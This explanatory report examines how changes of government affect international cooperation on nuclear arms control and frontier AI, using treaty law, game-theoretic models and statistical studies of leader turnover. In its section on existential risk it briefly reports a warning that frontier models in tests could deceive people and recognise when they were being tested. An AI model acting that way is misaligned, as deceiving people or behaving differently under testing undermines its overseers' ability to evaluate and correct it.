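# How national political change affects international cooperation on advanced AI and nuclear risk

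## What a change of government can alter

A change of government is the replacement of a state's leader or ruling party by election, succession or force. The new government inherits its predecessor's commitments to other states and has to decide which to keep. In 2018, for example, the Trump administration withdrew the United States from the nuclear deal with Iran that the Obama administration had reached three years earlier. The Arms Control Association's *The Growing Push to Halt and Reverse the New Nuclear Arms Race* (2026) lists the deal among agreements that have lapsed or been abandoned.

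Reversals like this could matter a great deal when the agreement concerns nuclear weapons or frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time. They matter only if a change of government in a major power alters its cooperation with other states, and this in turn alters the chance of a catastrophe. Cooperation can change without affecting that chance, because an agreement may have achieved little, or its former parties may go on behaving as before. A change of government can also increase cooperation. In 2021, soon after taking office, Joe Biden agreed with Vladimir Putin to extend New START, the last treaty limiting the two countries' strategic arsenals. According to the Arms Control Association, Donald Trump's team had refused to do so the year before.

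### Treaties, executive agreements and political commitments

How easily a new government can drop a promise depends partly on the legal form that the old one chose. In international law a treaty is any binding agreement between states. US law uses the word more narrowly, and Mulligan (2023), in *International Law and Agreements*, a guide for members of Congress, sets out the American categories:

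- A **treaty** binds the United States only after two thirds of the Senate approve it and the president ratifies it. If all hundred senators vote, 34 of them can stop it.
- An **executive agreement** also binds the country under international law, but the president makes it without that Senate vote.
- A **political commitment** creates no legal duty, though a government that breaks one may still pay a moral or political price.

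Presidents make most US commitments in one of the last two forms.

Mulligan finds it generally accepted that if a president has the power to make an executive agreement or a political commitment without Congress, the president can also end it without Congress. The Iran deal was a political commitment, so Trump could withdraw from it without a vote in Congress.

Some executive agreements rest on an act of Congress, and the act may set conditions. The 1948 law that authorised US membership of the World Health Organization reserved a right to leave on one year's notice. The Trump administration gave notice in 2020. Biden rescinded it on 20 January 2021, the day he took office, before the year had ended, so that withdrawal never took effect.

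The US Constitution sets out how the country joins a treaty but not how it leaves one. Members of Congress have fought presidents over this, sometimes in court. In practice, the need for Senate approval makes it hard to join a treaty but may do little to stop a president from leaving one. The Trump administration left two Senate-approved arms treaties, in 2019 and 2020, without asking the Senate to vote again.

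### The UN, the IAEA and the Non-Proliferation Treaty

Every UN member has one vote in the General Assembly. The UN Charter allows the Assembly to discuss nearly any international question and recommend action, but members need not follow its recommendations. Its firmest power is to approve the UN budget and set each member's share.

The Security Council has fifteen members, and every UN state has agreed to carry out its decisions. It can impose sanctions, or use military force if sanctions would not be enough. Ten members serve two-year terms. The other five, China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States, are permanent, and any one of them can veto a decision by voting against it, except on procedural matters. A permanent member that is party to a dispute must abstain when the Council votes on recommending a peaceful settlement. This rule doesn't cover sanctions or force,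 so a permanent member can veto such measures against itself.

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) promotes civilian nuclear technology and runs checks, called safeguards, to verify that states do not use it to make weapons. Under its Statute, the agency can examine the design of a nuclear plant, require records of the material that passes through it, and send inspectors to compare those records with the material present. The scope of an inspection depends on the state's agreement with the agency. Inspectors report any breach to the Director General, who passes the report to the Board of Governors, a committee of member states. The Board then informs all members, the UN General Assembly and the UN Security Council.

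The Board decides most questions by simple majority and no state has a veto, so no single state can block a finding of breach. The Board's own penalties are mild. It can cut off assistance, ask for the return of nuclear material and recommend that the members suspend the offender's rights. Harsher penalties are a matter for the Security Council, where any permanent member can veto them.

Most of these inspections exist because of the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), in force since 1970. The treaty text, published by the UN's disarmament office (UNODA) as *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT)*, defines a nuclear-weapon state as one that had exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967. The five states that qualify also hold the Security Council veto. They promise not to pass nuclear weapons to anyone and to negotiate in good faith towards disarmament. All other parties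 promise not to acquire nuclear weapons and must accept IAEA safeguards on all their peaceful nuclear activities. The treaty does not require the five to accept safeguards. A new government in Washington or Beijing therefore affects inspections mainly through its funding and votes, whereas a new government in a country without nuclear weapons can refuse to let inspectors in.

| | Can one major power block it? | Can it withhold money? | Can it leave? |
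|---|---|---|---|
| General Assembly | No. Important questions need two thirds of the votes cast | Yes. It loses its Assembly vote once it owes two full years' dues | The Charter has rules for suspension and expulsion, none for leaving |
| Security Council | Yes, if it is a permanent member | Yes, through the UN budget | Only by giving up its place in the UN |
| IAEA | No. The Board decides by majority, and by two thirds on the budget | Yes, with a similar loss of vote | Yes, by written notice, with no reason needed |
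| NPT | Any nuclear-weapon state can block an amendment | The treaty sets no dues | Yes, on three months' notice and with a statement of reasons |

Funding is probably the easiest of these levers to use. A government can fall almost two years behind on its dues, nearly half a US presidential term, before it faces any formal penalty. Even then, the UN's penalty applies only in the General Assembly, so a permanent member of the Security Council keeps its veto.

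A state leaving the NPT must tell the other parties and the Security Council which "extraordinary events" have endangered its supreme interests, although the state itself judges whether they have. Leaving the IAEA would not release a state from the NPT, because the IAEA's statute and the NPT are separate agreements.

The parties also hold a conference every five years to review the treaty. They seek consensus, so even a small state can block an outcome. The United Nations' *Review Conference Ends without Consensus Outcome amid Rising Nuclear Risks* (2026) describes the third failure in a row. A failed conference is a bad sign for the treaty's political health, but Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, pointed out after this one that the legal obligations of the 191 parties remain.

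### Cooperation on frontier AI so far

AI has nothing like this machinery. What exists is mostly a set of meetings, testing offices and declarations.

Britain hosted a summit on AI at Bletchley Park in November 2023, where governments promised to act on AI's gravest dangers (Lawless 2023, *Countries at UK summit vow to tackle AI's 'catastrophic' risks*). South Korea, France and India hosted later summits. In *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security*, Bruun, Palayer and Boulanin (2026) describe how the agenda widened from safety to include the benefits of AI. They also report that 62 states, including China, signed the Paris declaration of February 2025, while the United States and Britain did not.

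Several governments have also founded AI safety institutes, public bodies that test advanced systems and study their risks. The American one, now called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), has testing agreements with five leading developers, according to Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (2026). An executive order of June 2026 adds a voluntary framework under which developers can give the government up to 30 days' access to a model before release. The order expressly rules out compulsory licensing.

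In 2025, the UN General Assembly set up a scientific panel with a three-year remit to assess the evidence on AI, and the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a forum for governments. After the Dialogue met in Geneva in July 2026, it had a mandate for only one more meeting. China has promoted a World AI Cooperation Organization, which 29 countries signed an agreement to establish in July 2026. The United States leads Pax Silica, a non-binding partnership on supply chains for chips, AI and rare earths. Participants in a July 2026 discussion at Brookings saw few clear commitments in the Chinese project, and several wondered what the American one had to offer.

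Washington and Beijing also talk directly. In September 2026 they announced a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, to meet by November (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). They also announced a channel for communicating about AI incidents. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) shows the two governments' statements side by side. They match closely, except that the White House wrote "super intelligence", Trump's preferred name for AI, where the Chinese State Council wrote "AI". However, *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) noted that the leaders' summit had ended without a formal AI agreement. In November, by the US government's account, Trump and Xi Jinping agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions made with AI. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans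 in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) reported that neither side explained how this would work.

No international body can send inspectors into a data centre, demand the records of a training run or report a developer's breach to the Security Council. On AI and security more broadly, Bruun and colleagues judge that many of the talks held in 2025 were still exploratory, with governments agreeing on terms and naming their concerns. Nearly all of this cooperation consists of political commitments, which a US president can drop alone. A new government therefore has few commitments to abandon and faces few obstacles to abandoning them. It might also never make new agreements, which could well matter more than leaving existing ones.

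### The channels from domestic politics

A change of government can involve several changes, which often but not always happen together. The most visible is a new **leader**, who may hold different views and, in the United States, can end many commitments with a signature. The **supporting coalition**, the social groups the leader relies on to stay in power, may also change. When a president is succeeded by an ally with the same backers, the leader changes but the coalition does not, so there is less reason to expect a new foreign policy.

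The **legislature** can shift while the leader stays in office. In 1986, as Mulligan recounts, Congress overrode Ronald Reagan's veto and instructed the Secretary of State to terminate an air services agreement with South Africa, and the administration did so. **Officials and budgets** can change with even less public attention. The June 2026 order on access to unreleased models gave the lead to the Treasury and two security agencies, and only a consultative role to the standards institute that houses CAISI. Brookings found it unclear whether the new access scheme would connect to CAISI's testing. No election took place between CAISI's latest testing agreements, signed in May, and that order.

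Any of these shifts may affect whether a state joins an agreement, funds the work, complies, or exits. A state can remain a member but stop paying, or stay in a treaty and cheat. It can also comply with limits that no longer bind it, as a group of American, European and Russian experts asked the United States and Russia to do when New START expired in February 2026. A study that counts only exits will therefore miss much of the damage and some of the cooperation.

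The timing of a treaty exit is also weak evidence that a change of government caused it. The United States left the Open Skies Treaty, which allowed observation flights over members' territory, in 2020, when Trump had been in office for more than three years. Russia left the following year with Putin still in power. The United States left the treaty banning intermediate-range missiles in 2019, after it and Russia failed to resolve a dispute over compliance. Whether a change of government caused an exit depends on what the previous government would have done in the same circumstances.

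### Catastrophe and existential risk

A nuclear catastrophe here means a use of nuclear weapons that kills at least 10 million people. Existential risk is the risk of human extinction, or of a permanent loss of most of humanity's prospects. Ten million deaths would be among the worst events in history, but would amount to about one person in 800 worldwide. Some nuclear wars might kill far more people than that, but a forecast of nuclear catastrophe is not a forecast of extinction. An agreement could substantially lower the probability of nuclear catastrophe while barely changing the existential risk.

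The worry about AI concerns the larger risk more directly, because one feared outcome is that people lose the ability to control or shut down a very capable system. UNRIC's *From AI to 'killer robots'* reports a warning from Yoshua Bengio, co-chair of the UN's scientific panel, that frontier models in tests could deceive people and recognise when they were being tested. These findings come from tests, and it is disputed whether such abilities would lead to a permanent loss of control.

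Some invented figures show how the two questions combine. Suppose an inspection agreement would cut the chance of some catastrophe from 5% to 4%, and suppose a change of government lowers the chance that the agreement survives from 80% to 60%. The overall risk then rises from 4.2% to 4.4%. A dramatic political event has moved the danger by a fifth of a percentage point, which for a catastrophe of this size is still a lot. If the agreement had no effect on the danger, the rise would be zero, however bitter the quarrel over leaving it. (A new government may also change the risk in ways that have nothing to do with agreements, for instance by handling a crisis better or worse than the old one would have.)

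Whether the effect is good or bad is also open to argument. When the United States rejected the Global Dialogue in 2025, it argued that central control of AI would stifle innovation and strengthen authoritarian uses of the technology. If that is right about a particular scheme, a government that stays out of it might do no harm, or even some good. Similarly, arms treaty limits that one side keeps and the other secretly breaks can leave the compliant side worse off than having no limits.

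## Formal models of agreements between governments that may be replaced

Game theorists often model agreements between rival states as a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which both players gain from cooperating but each gains more by cheating. A repeated version of the game can also represent the prospect that a government will be replaced, and this prospect can make an agreement collapse before anyone has left office.

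### The repeated prisoner's dilemma

Suppose two governments have agreed to limit a weapon. In each period they choose, at the same time, whether to comply or cheat. Each gets *R* if both comply and *P* if both cheat. If only one cheats, the cheater gets *T* and the other gets *S*. Because *T* > *R* > *P* > *S*, each government does better by cheating in a single round, whatever the other does. Both cheat and get *P*, although both would have preferred *R*.

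If the game continues, a government that cheats today can lose its partner's cooperation later. Suppose both governments comply until one cheats, after which neither complies again. Let *d*, the discount factor, be the value today of one unit of payoff next period. Let *q* be the chance each period that a successor in either country ends the deal for reasons of its own, after which both sides get *P* in every period from then on.

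It is simplest to count only gains above *P*. A government that complies gains *R* − *P* this period. It gains the same next period if the deal survives, which has probability 1 − *q*, and it values that later gain at only *d* times as much. Each period's expected gain is therefore worth *d*(1 − *q*) times the one before, and the whole series adds up to

(*R* − *P*) / (1 − *d*(1 − *q*)).

A government that cheats gains *T* − *P* once and nothing afterwards. Complying is at least as good as cheating when the sum above is at least *T* − *P*, which rearranges to

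*d*(1 − *q*) ≥ (*T* − *R*) / (*T* − *P*).

If *T* = 5, *R* = 3, *P* = 1 and *d* = 0.6, the right-hand side is 2/4, or 0.5. When *q* is 0.10, the left-hand side is 0.6 × 0.9 = 0.54 and the deal holds. When *q* is 0.25, the left-hand side is 0.6 × 0.75 = 0.45 and the deal fails. With these values, the deal fails once *q* rises above about 0.17.

These numbers are invented, but some implications of the inequality don't depend on them. The government that signed the deal may itself cheat, because it expects too little future cooperation to make compliance worthwhile. Its partner has the same incentive, even if the partner's own politics are stable, because *q* is the chance that either side ends the deal. The two countries' risks also combine. If each has an independent 10% chance per period of producing a government that ends the deal, the deal survives a period with probability 0.81. The left-hand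 side is then 0.6 × 0.81 = 0.486, which is just too low to satisfy the inequality.

Patience can offset a lot of turnover. If a period is a four-year presidential term, a *d* of 0.6 amounts to about 0.88 a year, which is less impatient than it first looks. At *d* = 0.9 per term, the same deal would survive any *q* up to 0.44.

The model's harshest assumption is that a deal never returns once it ends. Governments sometimes revive agreements their predecessors dropped, as Biden did when he cancelled the US withdrawal from the World Health Organization. Suppose instead that after a successor ends the deal, there is an even chance each period that a later government restores it. With *d* = 0.6 and *q* = 0.25, and counting gains above *P*, complying is then worth about 4.1 and cheating is worth 4, so the deal holds after all. This requires governments to treat a deal that lapsed for political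 reasons differently from one that ended because someone cheated.

### Hidden or decisive cheating

The basic game also assumes that each side sees at once what the other has done. If a government can cheat for *k* periods before its partner finds out, it collects *T* in each of them, and the condition for compliance becomes

[*d*(1 − *q*)]^*k* ≥ (*T* − *R*) / (*T* − *P*).

The deal in the example fails with a delay of two periods and *d* = 0.6, even if neither government will ever change, because 0.6 × 0.6 is only 0.36. At *d* = 0.9 it can hold, but the highest *q* at which it does so falls from 0.44 to 0.21. Poor verification can therefore cause an agreement between perfectly stable governments to fail, and it makes other agreements much more vulnerable to elections.

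A decisive advantage from cheating raises *T*. If *T* were 21, the right-hand side would be 0.9, and a government with a *d* of 0.6 would not comply. In the extreme case, the winner's advantage is permanent, so there is no later round in which to punish it and the threat of retaliation does not deter cheating.

The repeated game probably fits limits on large existing arsenals best. A state that secretly builds some extra missiles gains an advantage, but a rival with many weapons can still retaliate and can build more. The game fits less well when a state without nuclear weapons secretly makes its first one, because its neighbours may be unable to reverse that.

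Whether a repeated prisoner's dilemma fits frontier AI depends on how hard it would be to reverse a lead. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, models a pause in which a secret advance is irreversible unless the rival detects it and responds in time, so deterrence depends on monitoring and hardly at all on later rounds. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) rejects the prisoner's dilemma as a model of a race to superintelligence, arguing that the race is so dangerous that states would rather cooperate if they trusted each other enough. On this view, a change of government could harm cooperation only by reducing trust below the level needed.

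### Punishing the leader instead of the country

In the game above, other states permanently blame a country that cheats. *The Impact of Leadership Turnover and Domestic Institutions on International Cooperation* (McGillivray and Smith, 2005) instead assumes that they blame the leader. They refuse to cooperate while that leader is in office but are willing to start again with a successor. In this model, governments also choose how deeply to cooperate and observe each other's conduct only imperfectly.

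Citizens then have a reason to remove a leader whom other states have caught cheating. With the numbers used earlier, the country loses *R* − *P* = 2 in every period it keeps that leader. Citizens remove the leader if doing so hurts them less than losing that cooperation would. Leaders who are easy to replace know this, and McGillivray and Smith conclude that other states can expect deeper and more reliable cooperation from them. A dictator whom only a coup can remove has less to fear, since such a leader can cheat and stay in power. Relations may then stay frozen until the dictator leaves.

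Turnover can restore cooperation as well as break it, depending on why leaders lose office. In the basic game, *q* represents changes unrelated to the agreement, such as an election fought over inflation, which only shorten the time horizon. In McGillivray and Smith's model, leaders lose office for cheating, and that prospect deters them from doing so.

This discipline works only if the leader still wants something from the voters. Conconi and Sahuguet, in *Reelection Incentives and the Sustainability of International Cooperation*, study a prisoner's dilemma between countries that last forever but whose leaders serve limited terms. They find that full cooperation is sustainable only if the leaders can stand for reelection. By this reasoning, a US president would be a less reliable partner in a second term than in a first, unless the president cares about a legacy or the party's next candidate.

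McGillivray and Smith's argument depends mainly on the assumptions that other states can tell which leader cheated and that they are satisfied once that leader has gone. Governments often say that their quarrel is with a leader and not a country. George W. Bush insisted that the United States had no quarrel with the Iraqi people when it invaded Iraq, an example that opens the publisher's description of McGillivray and Smith (2008), *Punishing the Prince*. But a secret weapons programme may well outlast the leader who started it, and the successor might inherit a bomb or a trained AI model without being punished for it. The theory is more convincing for open breaches, such as the expulsion of inspectors, which a new government can reverse.

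### Getting an agreement past domestic opponents

A leader who sincerely wants to cooperate may still fail to deliver. *Diplomacy and domestic politics* (Putnam, 1988) describes international negotiation as a two-level game in which governments bargain with each other and each then has to secure acceptance of the result at home. Putnam calls this acceptance ratification, a term that covers a vote in the US Senate as well as the consent of any ministry, army or trade union whose cooperation the deal requires. Ratification also occurs outside democracies. In 1930, for example, the Japanese military had a special role in ratifying a naval treaty.

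Putnam's central idea is the **win-set**, the set of deals that would win acceptance at home if the only alternative were no deal. An agreement is possible only if the two countries' win-sets overlap. Suppose that country A's legislature will accept at most 12 foreign inspections a year, and country B's insists on at least 8. Any number from 8 to 12 can pass in both countries. If an election in A lowers its limit to 9, a deal is still possible, and A's negotiators have a stronger bargaining position because they can truthfully say they cannot go higher. If the limit falls to 7, no deal can pass in both countries.

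Putnam argues that the two-thirds rule in the Senate strengthens American negotiators but also makes other countries warier of dealing with them. During the Panama Canal talks, for instance, Jimmy Carter warned Panama's leader, Omar Torrijos, that further US concessions would endanger the treaty in the Senate.

A small win-set also raises the risk of what Putnam calls involuntary defection, in which a government breaks its word because it cannot get the deal approved at home. The prisoner's dilemma covers only voluntary defection. Outsiders can find it hard to tell the two apart, and a government that has changed its mind may find it convenient to blame its legislature.

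Domestic division can make agreement easier. In one of Putnam's examples, 45% of the people who must ratify would accept only deal A, 45% would accept only deal B, and 10% would accept either. Each deal would then win 55% of the vote against no deal. If instead 90% would accept only A and 10% would accept either, only A could pass, so the more united country has the smaller win-set. This assumes that a simple majority is enough to ratify, but under a two-thirds rule, the divided country could ratify neither deal.

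Arms control is a case where Putnam expects domestic division to harm cooperation. Hardly anyone complains that a treaty cuts the other side's weapons too much, so the main disagreement is over how much risk of no deal to accept, and the hawks limit what the government can agree to.

Putnam's main case also fits poorly with the simple prisoner's dilemma. At a summit in Bonn in 1978, West Germany and Japan promised to stimulate their economies, and Carter promised to end US controls on oil prices. The Germans and Japanese irrevocably carried out their part more than six months before Carter decided how to carry out his, and nearly two years before his decision took effect. Carter could have accepted their concessions and done nothing, but he kept his promise. Putnam attributes this to the political and diplomatic damage that breaking it would have caused. Each government also contained a faction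 that already wanted the policy it had promised, so these promises were easier to keep than an unwelcome limit on weapons would be.

The two-level game fits nuclear treaties well, since the US Senate must approve them and a few seats can decide the vote. It explains less about AI, where most commitments so far need no vote. Ratification in Putnam's wider sense may still matter for AI, because a president who promises other governments results from US tests needs the developers' consent as long as their cooperation with testing is voluntary. The model doesn't help with hidden cheating, because Putnam focuses on whether a government can carry out a promise and says little about whether anyone could check.

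### Bargaining in the shadow of an election

Even after a deal is ratified, a newly elected government can reopen it. In 1974 Britain's Labour Party took office and renegotiated the terms on which a Conservative government had joined the European Economic Community the year before. *Re-election and Renegotiation* (Buisseret and Bernhardt, 2018) examines how the prospect of renegotiation affects the original deal.

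In one model, a foreign government offers a home government concessions in return for taking part in a joint project. The home country then holds an election between a party relatively friendly to the project and a more hostile one. Events may also make the project more or less attractive at home. Either side can then propose new terms. If the other side refuses, the old terms stand, though the home government can always withdraw.

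Buisseret and Bernhardt prove that when the deal has no effect on the election, the chance of a hostile successor makes no difference to whether the two governments sign. They sign whenever the project's immediate value to the two of them combined is positive. This differs from the repeated prisoner's dilemma, where a high enough *q* destroys the deal, because in their model the foreign government pays only in periods when the home government takes part, so neither side risks being the only one to comply. Turnover is therefore much less of a threat to agreements in which each side can stop delivering as soon as the other does.

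The results change once voters take the deal into account. All voters want larger concessions, whatever they think of the project, and the hostile party can bargain harder because its threat to walk out is more believable. Voters lean towards that party when they think they can get more concessions, and towards the friendly party when they already have good terms, because it is more likely to preserve them.

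In a made-up example of this effect, the project is worth 3 to the foreign government, −1 to the friendly party and −2 to the hostile party. Its value to the median voter, who decides the election, is equally likely to lie anywhere between −2 and 2. Under Buisseret and Bernhardt's formula, the hostile party has a 75% chance of winning if the concession offered is worth 0.5, but a 50% chance if it is worth 1.5.

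A friendly government and its foreign partner both want a generous deal before an election. If the election is close enough, they will sign even when the project's immediate value to them is negative. Good terms weaken the case for re-electing a hostile government, so an approaching election can stop it from signing a deal that would benefit both countries. As evidence that elections improve a government's terms, Buisseret and Bernhardt cite research which found that the International Monetary Fund asked for milder labour reforms when it negotiated a loan within six months of an election.

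They also qualify Putnam's claim that domestic opposition is a bargaining advantage. If a hostile legislature has to ratify the agreement, greater hostility forces the foreign government to offer more. But if the hostile party has to win an election first, becoming more extreme may make it less electable, and the foreign government can then offer less.

The most important assumption here is that each side sees immediately whether the other is taking part and loses little if the other stops. Lifting sanctions in exchange for limits on uranium enrichment comes fairly close to meeting this assumption if inspectors are present, and selling advanced chips in return for inspections of data centres might too. A pause in training frontier models would not meet it if one side could build a lasting lead before the other noticed. The model also includes elections in only one of the two countries, which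 may be roughly right for talks between Washington and Beijing.

An incumbent may have an electoral reason to want a weak agreement. *The Political Economy of Weak Treaties* (Battaglini and Harstad, 2016) proposes an explanation for why democracies have signed hundreds of environmental agreements, most of them without effective monitoring or enforcement. In its theory, an incumbent can set itself apart from a challenger by agreeing to low penalties. If the penalties were severe enough to make any government comply, voters who care about compliance would have less reason to re-elect the incumbent. Most international commitments on AI also lack effective monitoring or enforcement, but there are simpler explanations, including disagreement about the risks.

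### How new leaders and their rivals test each other

A change of government can also raise the risk of conflict when there is no agreement to break. *The Turnover Trap* (Wolford 2007) models crises between states whose leaders differ in resolve, roughly their willingness to fight. Leaders know their own resolve, but their rivals do not, and the outcome of a crisis affects whether a leader stays in office. New leaders therefore have a reason to bluff, since a reputation for toughness may deter later challenges. Their rivals have a reason to push them, in case they are weak. Both behaviors make war more likely, even though both sides would prefer to avoid it.

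Wu, Licht and Wolford (2021) argue in *Same as the Old Boss?* that the trap requires two conditions. Rivals must be unsure about the new leader, and both sides must expect to deal with each other for some time. Whether both conditions hold at once depends on the political system and on whether the new leader inherits the predecessor's supporting coalition. The table follows Licht's explanation in Binghamton University's *Turnover test*.

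| New leader | Are rivals unsure how the leader will act? | Do they expect the leader to last? | Does the theory predict a trap? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Democratic, same coalition | Less so, as the leader serves the same voters | Yes, usually for a set term | No |
| Democratic, different coalition | Yes | Yes, usually for a set term | Yes |
| Autocratic, same coalition | Yes, as few people can constrain the leader | Yes | Yes |
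| Autocratic, different coalition | Yes | Often not, as rivals at home may strike back | No |

A test of this on disputes between strategic rivals from 1918 to 2007 found that the probability of escalation fell the longer a leader had been in office, but only after the two types of succession predicted to create a trap. Ratner's *The Leftovers* adds that the same analysis found democratic turnover slightly less dangerous overall than autocratic turnover, and that few of these confrontations end in war. Donald Trump and Kim Jong Un, who traded threats in 2017, illustrate the two dangerous types of succession. Trump had replaced a president of the other party, and Kim had inherited his father's regime.

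The decline over time may instead occur because leaders who start wars lose office sooner, leaving more cautious leaders among the long-serving. But this would not obviously explain why the decline appears after only two of the four types of succession, so the result lends the theory some support.

The assumption that resolve is private fits nuclear crises very well, since nobody can be sure whether a leader would use nuclear weapons. But the test uses data from 1918 to 2007, when no two states fought a nuclear war, so it cannot show whether leaders bluff as freely when the stakes are that high. In a confrontation over AI, governments might be as unsure about each other's capabilities as about their resolve, and a leader's years in office would reveal less about capabilities than about resolve.

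Schub (2020), in *When Prospective Leader Turnover Promotes Peace*, identifies conditions under which expected turnover instead makes peace more likely. Peace is expensive because states must pay for forces to deter their rivals, and the cost can vary greatly over time, as PRI (2021) explains in an account of Schub's work. A state that finds a rival's current leader expensive to deter may still hold back from war if it expects the next leader to be less expensive to deter. This theory is compatible with the turnover trap, because the restraint comes before the change of government and the testing comes after it. Schub's reasoning is weaker if a rival is close to a decisive lead in weapons or AI, because the state may then think it too dangerous to wait.

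## Statistical studies of leader change and international commitments

A new leader may break an inherited agreement, keep it, or revive one that had lapsed. Political scientists have tried to find out how often each happens by comparing what many governments did before and after a change of leader. The results depend a lot on the type of commitment. In these studies, democracies are fairly reliable on average, which is hard to reconcile with what the United States has done since 2017.

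### Coding a change of supporting coalition

Several of these studies use CHISOLS (Change in Source of Leader Support), a dataset that Mattes, Leeds and Matsumura (2016) introduced. It separates leader changes that bring a new supporting coalition to power from those that don't.

*Arming the new Sheriff in Town* (Mehrl, 2025) describes the simple rules coders use to identify changes in a leader's supporting coalition, since they cannot observe the supporters directly. In a democracy, they record a change when the successor comes from a different party. In an autocracy, they record one when a new regime or ruling clique takes over, but not when one general replaces another within the same junta or power passes within a royal family. By this measure, about half of all leader changes bring in a new supporting coalition.

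The first release of the data covered 2,412 leaders in 169 countries from 1919 to 2008, according to Rice University's *New data provides insight into foreign-policy changes during leadership transition* (2016). QoG's political data catalogue entry, *Change in Source of Leader Support*, describes a later version that runs to 2018. The data leave out countries with fewer than about half a million people.

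Party is a rough guide to who supports a leader. When Olaf Scholz replaced Angela Merkel as German chancellor in December 2021, the chancellor's party changed, but Scholz's Social Democrats had already been partners in Merkel's government. For that reason, Mattes (2023), in *Why U.S. Foreign Policy Is More Consistent Than Is Generally Assumed*, expected little change in German policy. She also thinks Biden kept much of Trump's trade policy partly because both were competing for the same blue-collar workers. Coding by party alone would record a new supporting coalition in both cases. If the data contain many such cases, the studies will tend to understate how much a real change of coalition matters.

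### Alliances, UN votes and sanctions

In *Interests, Institutions, and the Reliability of International Commitments*, Leeds, Mattes and Vogel (2009) examined whether states abandoned alliances with one other state before the scheduled end date, using data from 1919 to 2001. A change in the coalition supporting the leader made this more likely in non-democracies, but they found no effect in democracies.

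*Political Leadership Changes and the Withdrawal from Military Coalition Operations, 1946–2001* (Pilster, Böhmelt and Tago, 2015) summarises Gartzke and Gleditsch (2004) as finding, by contrast, that regular changes of leader make democracies less reliable allies. Both findings could be right, since a state can leave an alliance treaty in force and then fail to help when war comes.

In *Domestic Interests, Democracy, and Foreign Policy Change* (2022), Leeds and Mattes extended the test to alliances, votes in the UN General Assembly, economic sanctions and trade. They chose these policies because the four differ in how much they divide the public, how much control a leader has over them, and whether international law constrains the choice. For example, an alliance often needs the legislature's approval and can be a binding treaty, while the executive alone decides a General Assembly vote,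 which few voters care about.

In all four areas, policy was more likely to change when a new supporting coalition took over. Democracies tended to be steadier than other states after such a change, except in trade. Mattes says in her interview that a new coalition's effect on sanctions appears only when the researchers exclude the United States from the data, because that country uses sanctions so consistently.

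The result on UN votes agrees with an earlier study by Mattes, Leeds and Carroll (2015). Mehrl lists that study among the studies that found larger shifts when the supporting coalition changed and when the country was not a democracy.

One reason democracies might be steadier, according to Mattes, is that their leaders need many supporters, about half the voters in a system like the American one. Two successive leaders will therefore share some supporters even if they come from rival parties, and both have to appeal to voters in the middle. A military ruler needs far fewer supporters and may share none with the previous ruler.

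The other reason is that legislatures, courts and officials can obstruct a leader who does want change. When South Africa's government tried to leave the International Criminal Court, South African courts ruled that it needed parliament's approval, and the country stayed. Rodrigo Duterte announced that the Philippines would move away from the United States and towards China, but this largely did not happen, partly because the American alliance was so ingrained in the bureaucracy.

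UN voting helps distinguish between these explanations. A president can change a vote by instructing an ambassador, and the legislature and courts have little say. If democracies' votes still stay steady when leaders change, shared supporters are probably part of the reason, although career diplomats might be too.

### Trade and arms orders

Trade is the exception to the rule about democracies. Leeds and Mattes found that democracies and non-democracies alike were more likely to change whom they bought from, and how much, after a new supporting coalition took over. Trade deals have clear winners and losers, so a party backed by steelworkers and one backed by port workers may want different policies. Mehrl reports that Bobick and Smith (2013) also found an effect for new leaders in general, who make disputes at the World Trade Organization more likely both to start and to end.

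Mehrl expected to find a similar pattern in the arms trade but did not. His data cover pairs of countries from 1950 to 2022 in which one had recently supplied the other with major weapons. For each pair and year, he recorded whether the buyer placed at least one new order, then tested whether orders became less likely in the year after the buyer's leader changed.

Mehrl compared each pair of countries with itself over time rather than with other pairs, because countries that often change leaders may also differ in what they buy. He also allowed for events that affected the whole world in a given year, such as the end of the Cold War, and controlled for factors including wealth, military spending, armed conflict and shared alliances.

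A change of leader alone had no statistically significant effect. A new supporting coalition lowered the chance of an order by 1.5 percentage points, but this effect was significant only in the most elaborate of Mehrl's four main models, and Mehrl considers an effect of this size negligible. The effect was no larger in autocracies, in autocracies where one person held most of the power, or when he looked only at a country's largest suppliers.

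He suggests that suppliers keep selling to gain influence over the new leader. But the average might hide differences between suppliers. After the army seized power in Myanmar in 2021, China and Russia kept supplying weapons, while Israel, South Korea and the Netherlands, which had sold arms to the previous government, no longer appear among the reported suppliers. The study also records only whether an order took place, not its size, and it tracks new leaders only in the buying country. It therefore cannot show what happens when the supplier changes government, which is the more worrying case for a country that depends on American protection.

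### Ratifying treaties

A new government can harm cooperation by failing to finish what its predecessor began. Böhmelt (2019), in *International Treaty Ratification and Leader Turnover*, tested this on multilateral treaties since the Cold War. He counted only leader changes that brought in a new supporting coalition, and only cases where the previous leader had plausibly wanted to ratify. These changes made ratification less likely.

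The restriction makes sense for his purpose, but it means Böhmelt could hardly have found that turnover helps. If the old leader supported a treaty, a successor with different supporters can only be as keen or less keen. He left out cases in which an enthusiastic leader replaces a reluctant one. His result is evidence that governments drop their predecessors' unfinished treaties, but it doesn't measure the net effect of elections on treaty-making.

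Political change can also help end hostile relations between states. *Sources of Leader Support and Interstate Rivalry*, which uses the CHISOLS data, reports that a rivalry is much more likely to end when the coalition supporting a rival's leader changes. New supporters may have less invested in an old rivalry, just as they may in an old alliance.

### Leaving a joint war

Pilster and his co-authors studied 143 troop contributions that 62 states made to 43 joint combat operations between 1946 and 2001. In 19 cases, or 13%, the country left early or otherwise abandoned the mission before the state leading it did. At least one change of leader took place during 33 of the contributions.

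Pilster and colleagues found that a change of leader raised the likelihood of early withdrawal by about 10 percentage points on average, a large effect given an overall rate of 13%. They offer three reasons: new leaders may have different goals in the war, may judge its progress more soberly than those who started it, and owe less to the interest groups and allies who want it to continue. Their opening example is Spain in 2004, where José Luis Rodríguez Zapatero promised during the campaign to bring the country's 1,300 soldiers home from Iraq and did so less than two months after winning.

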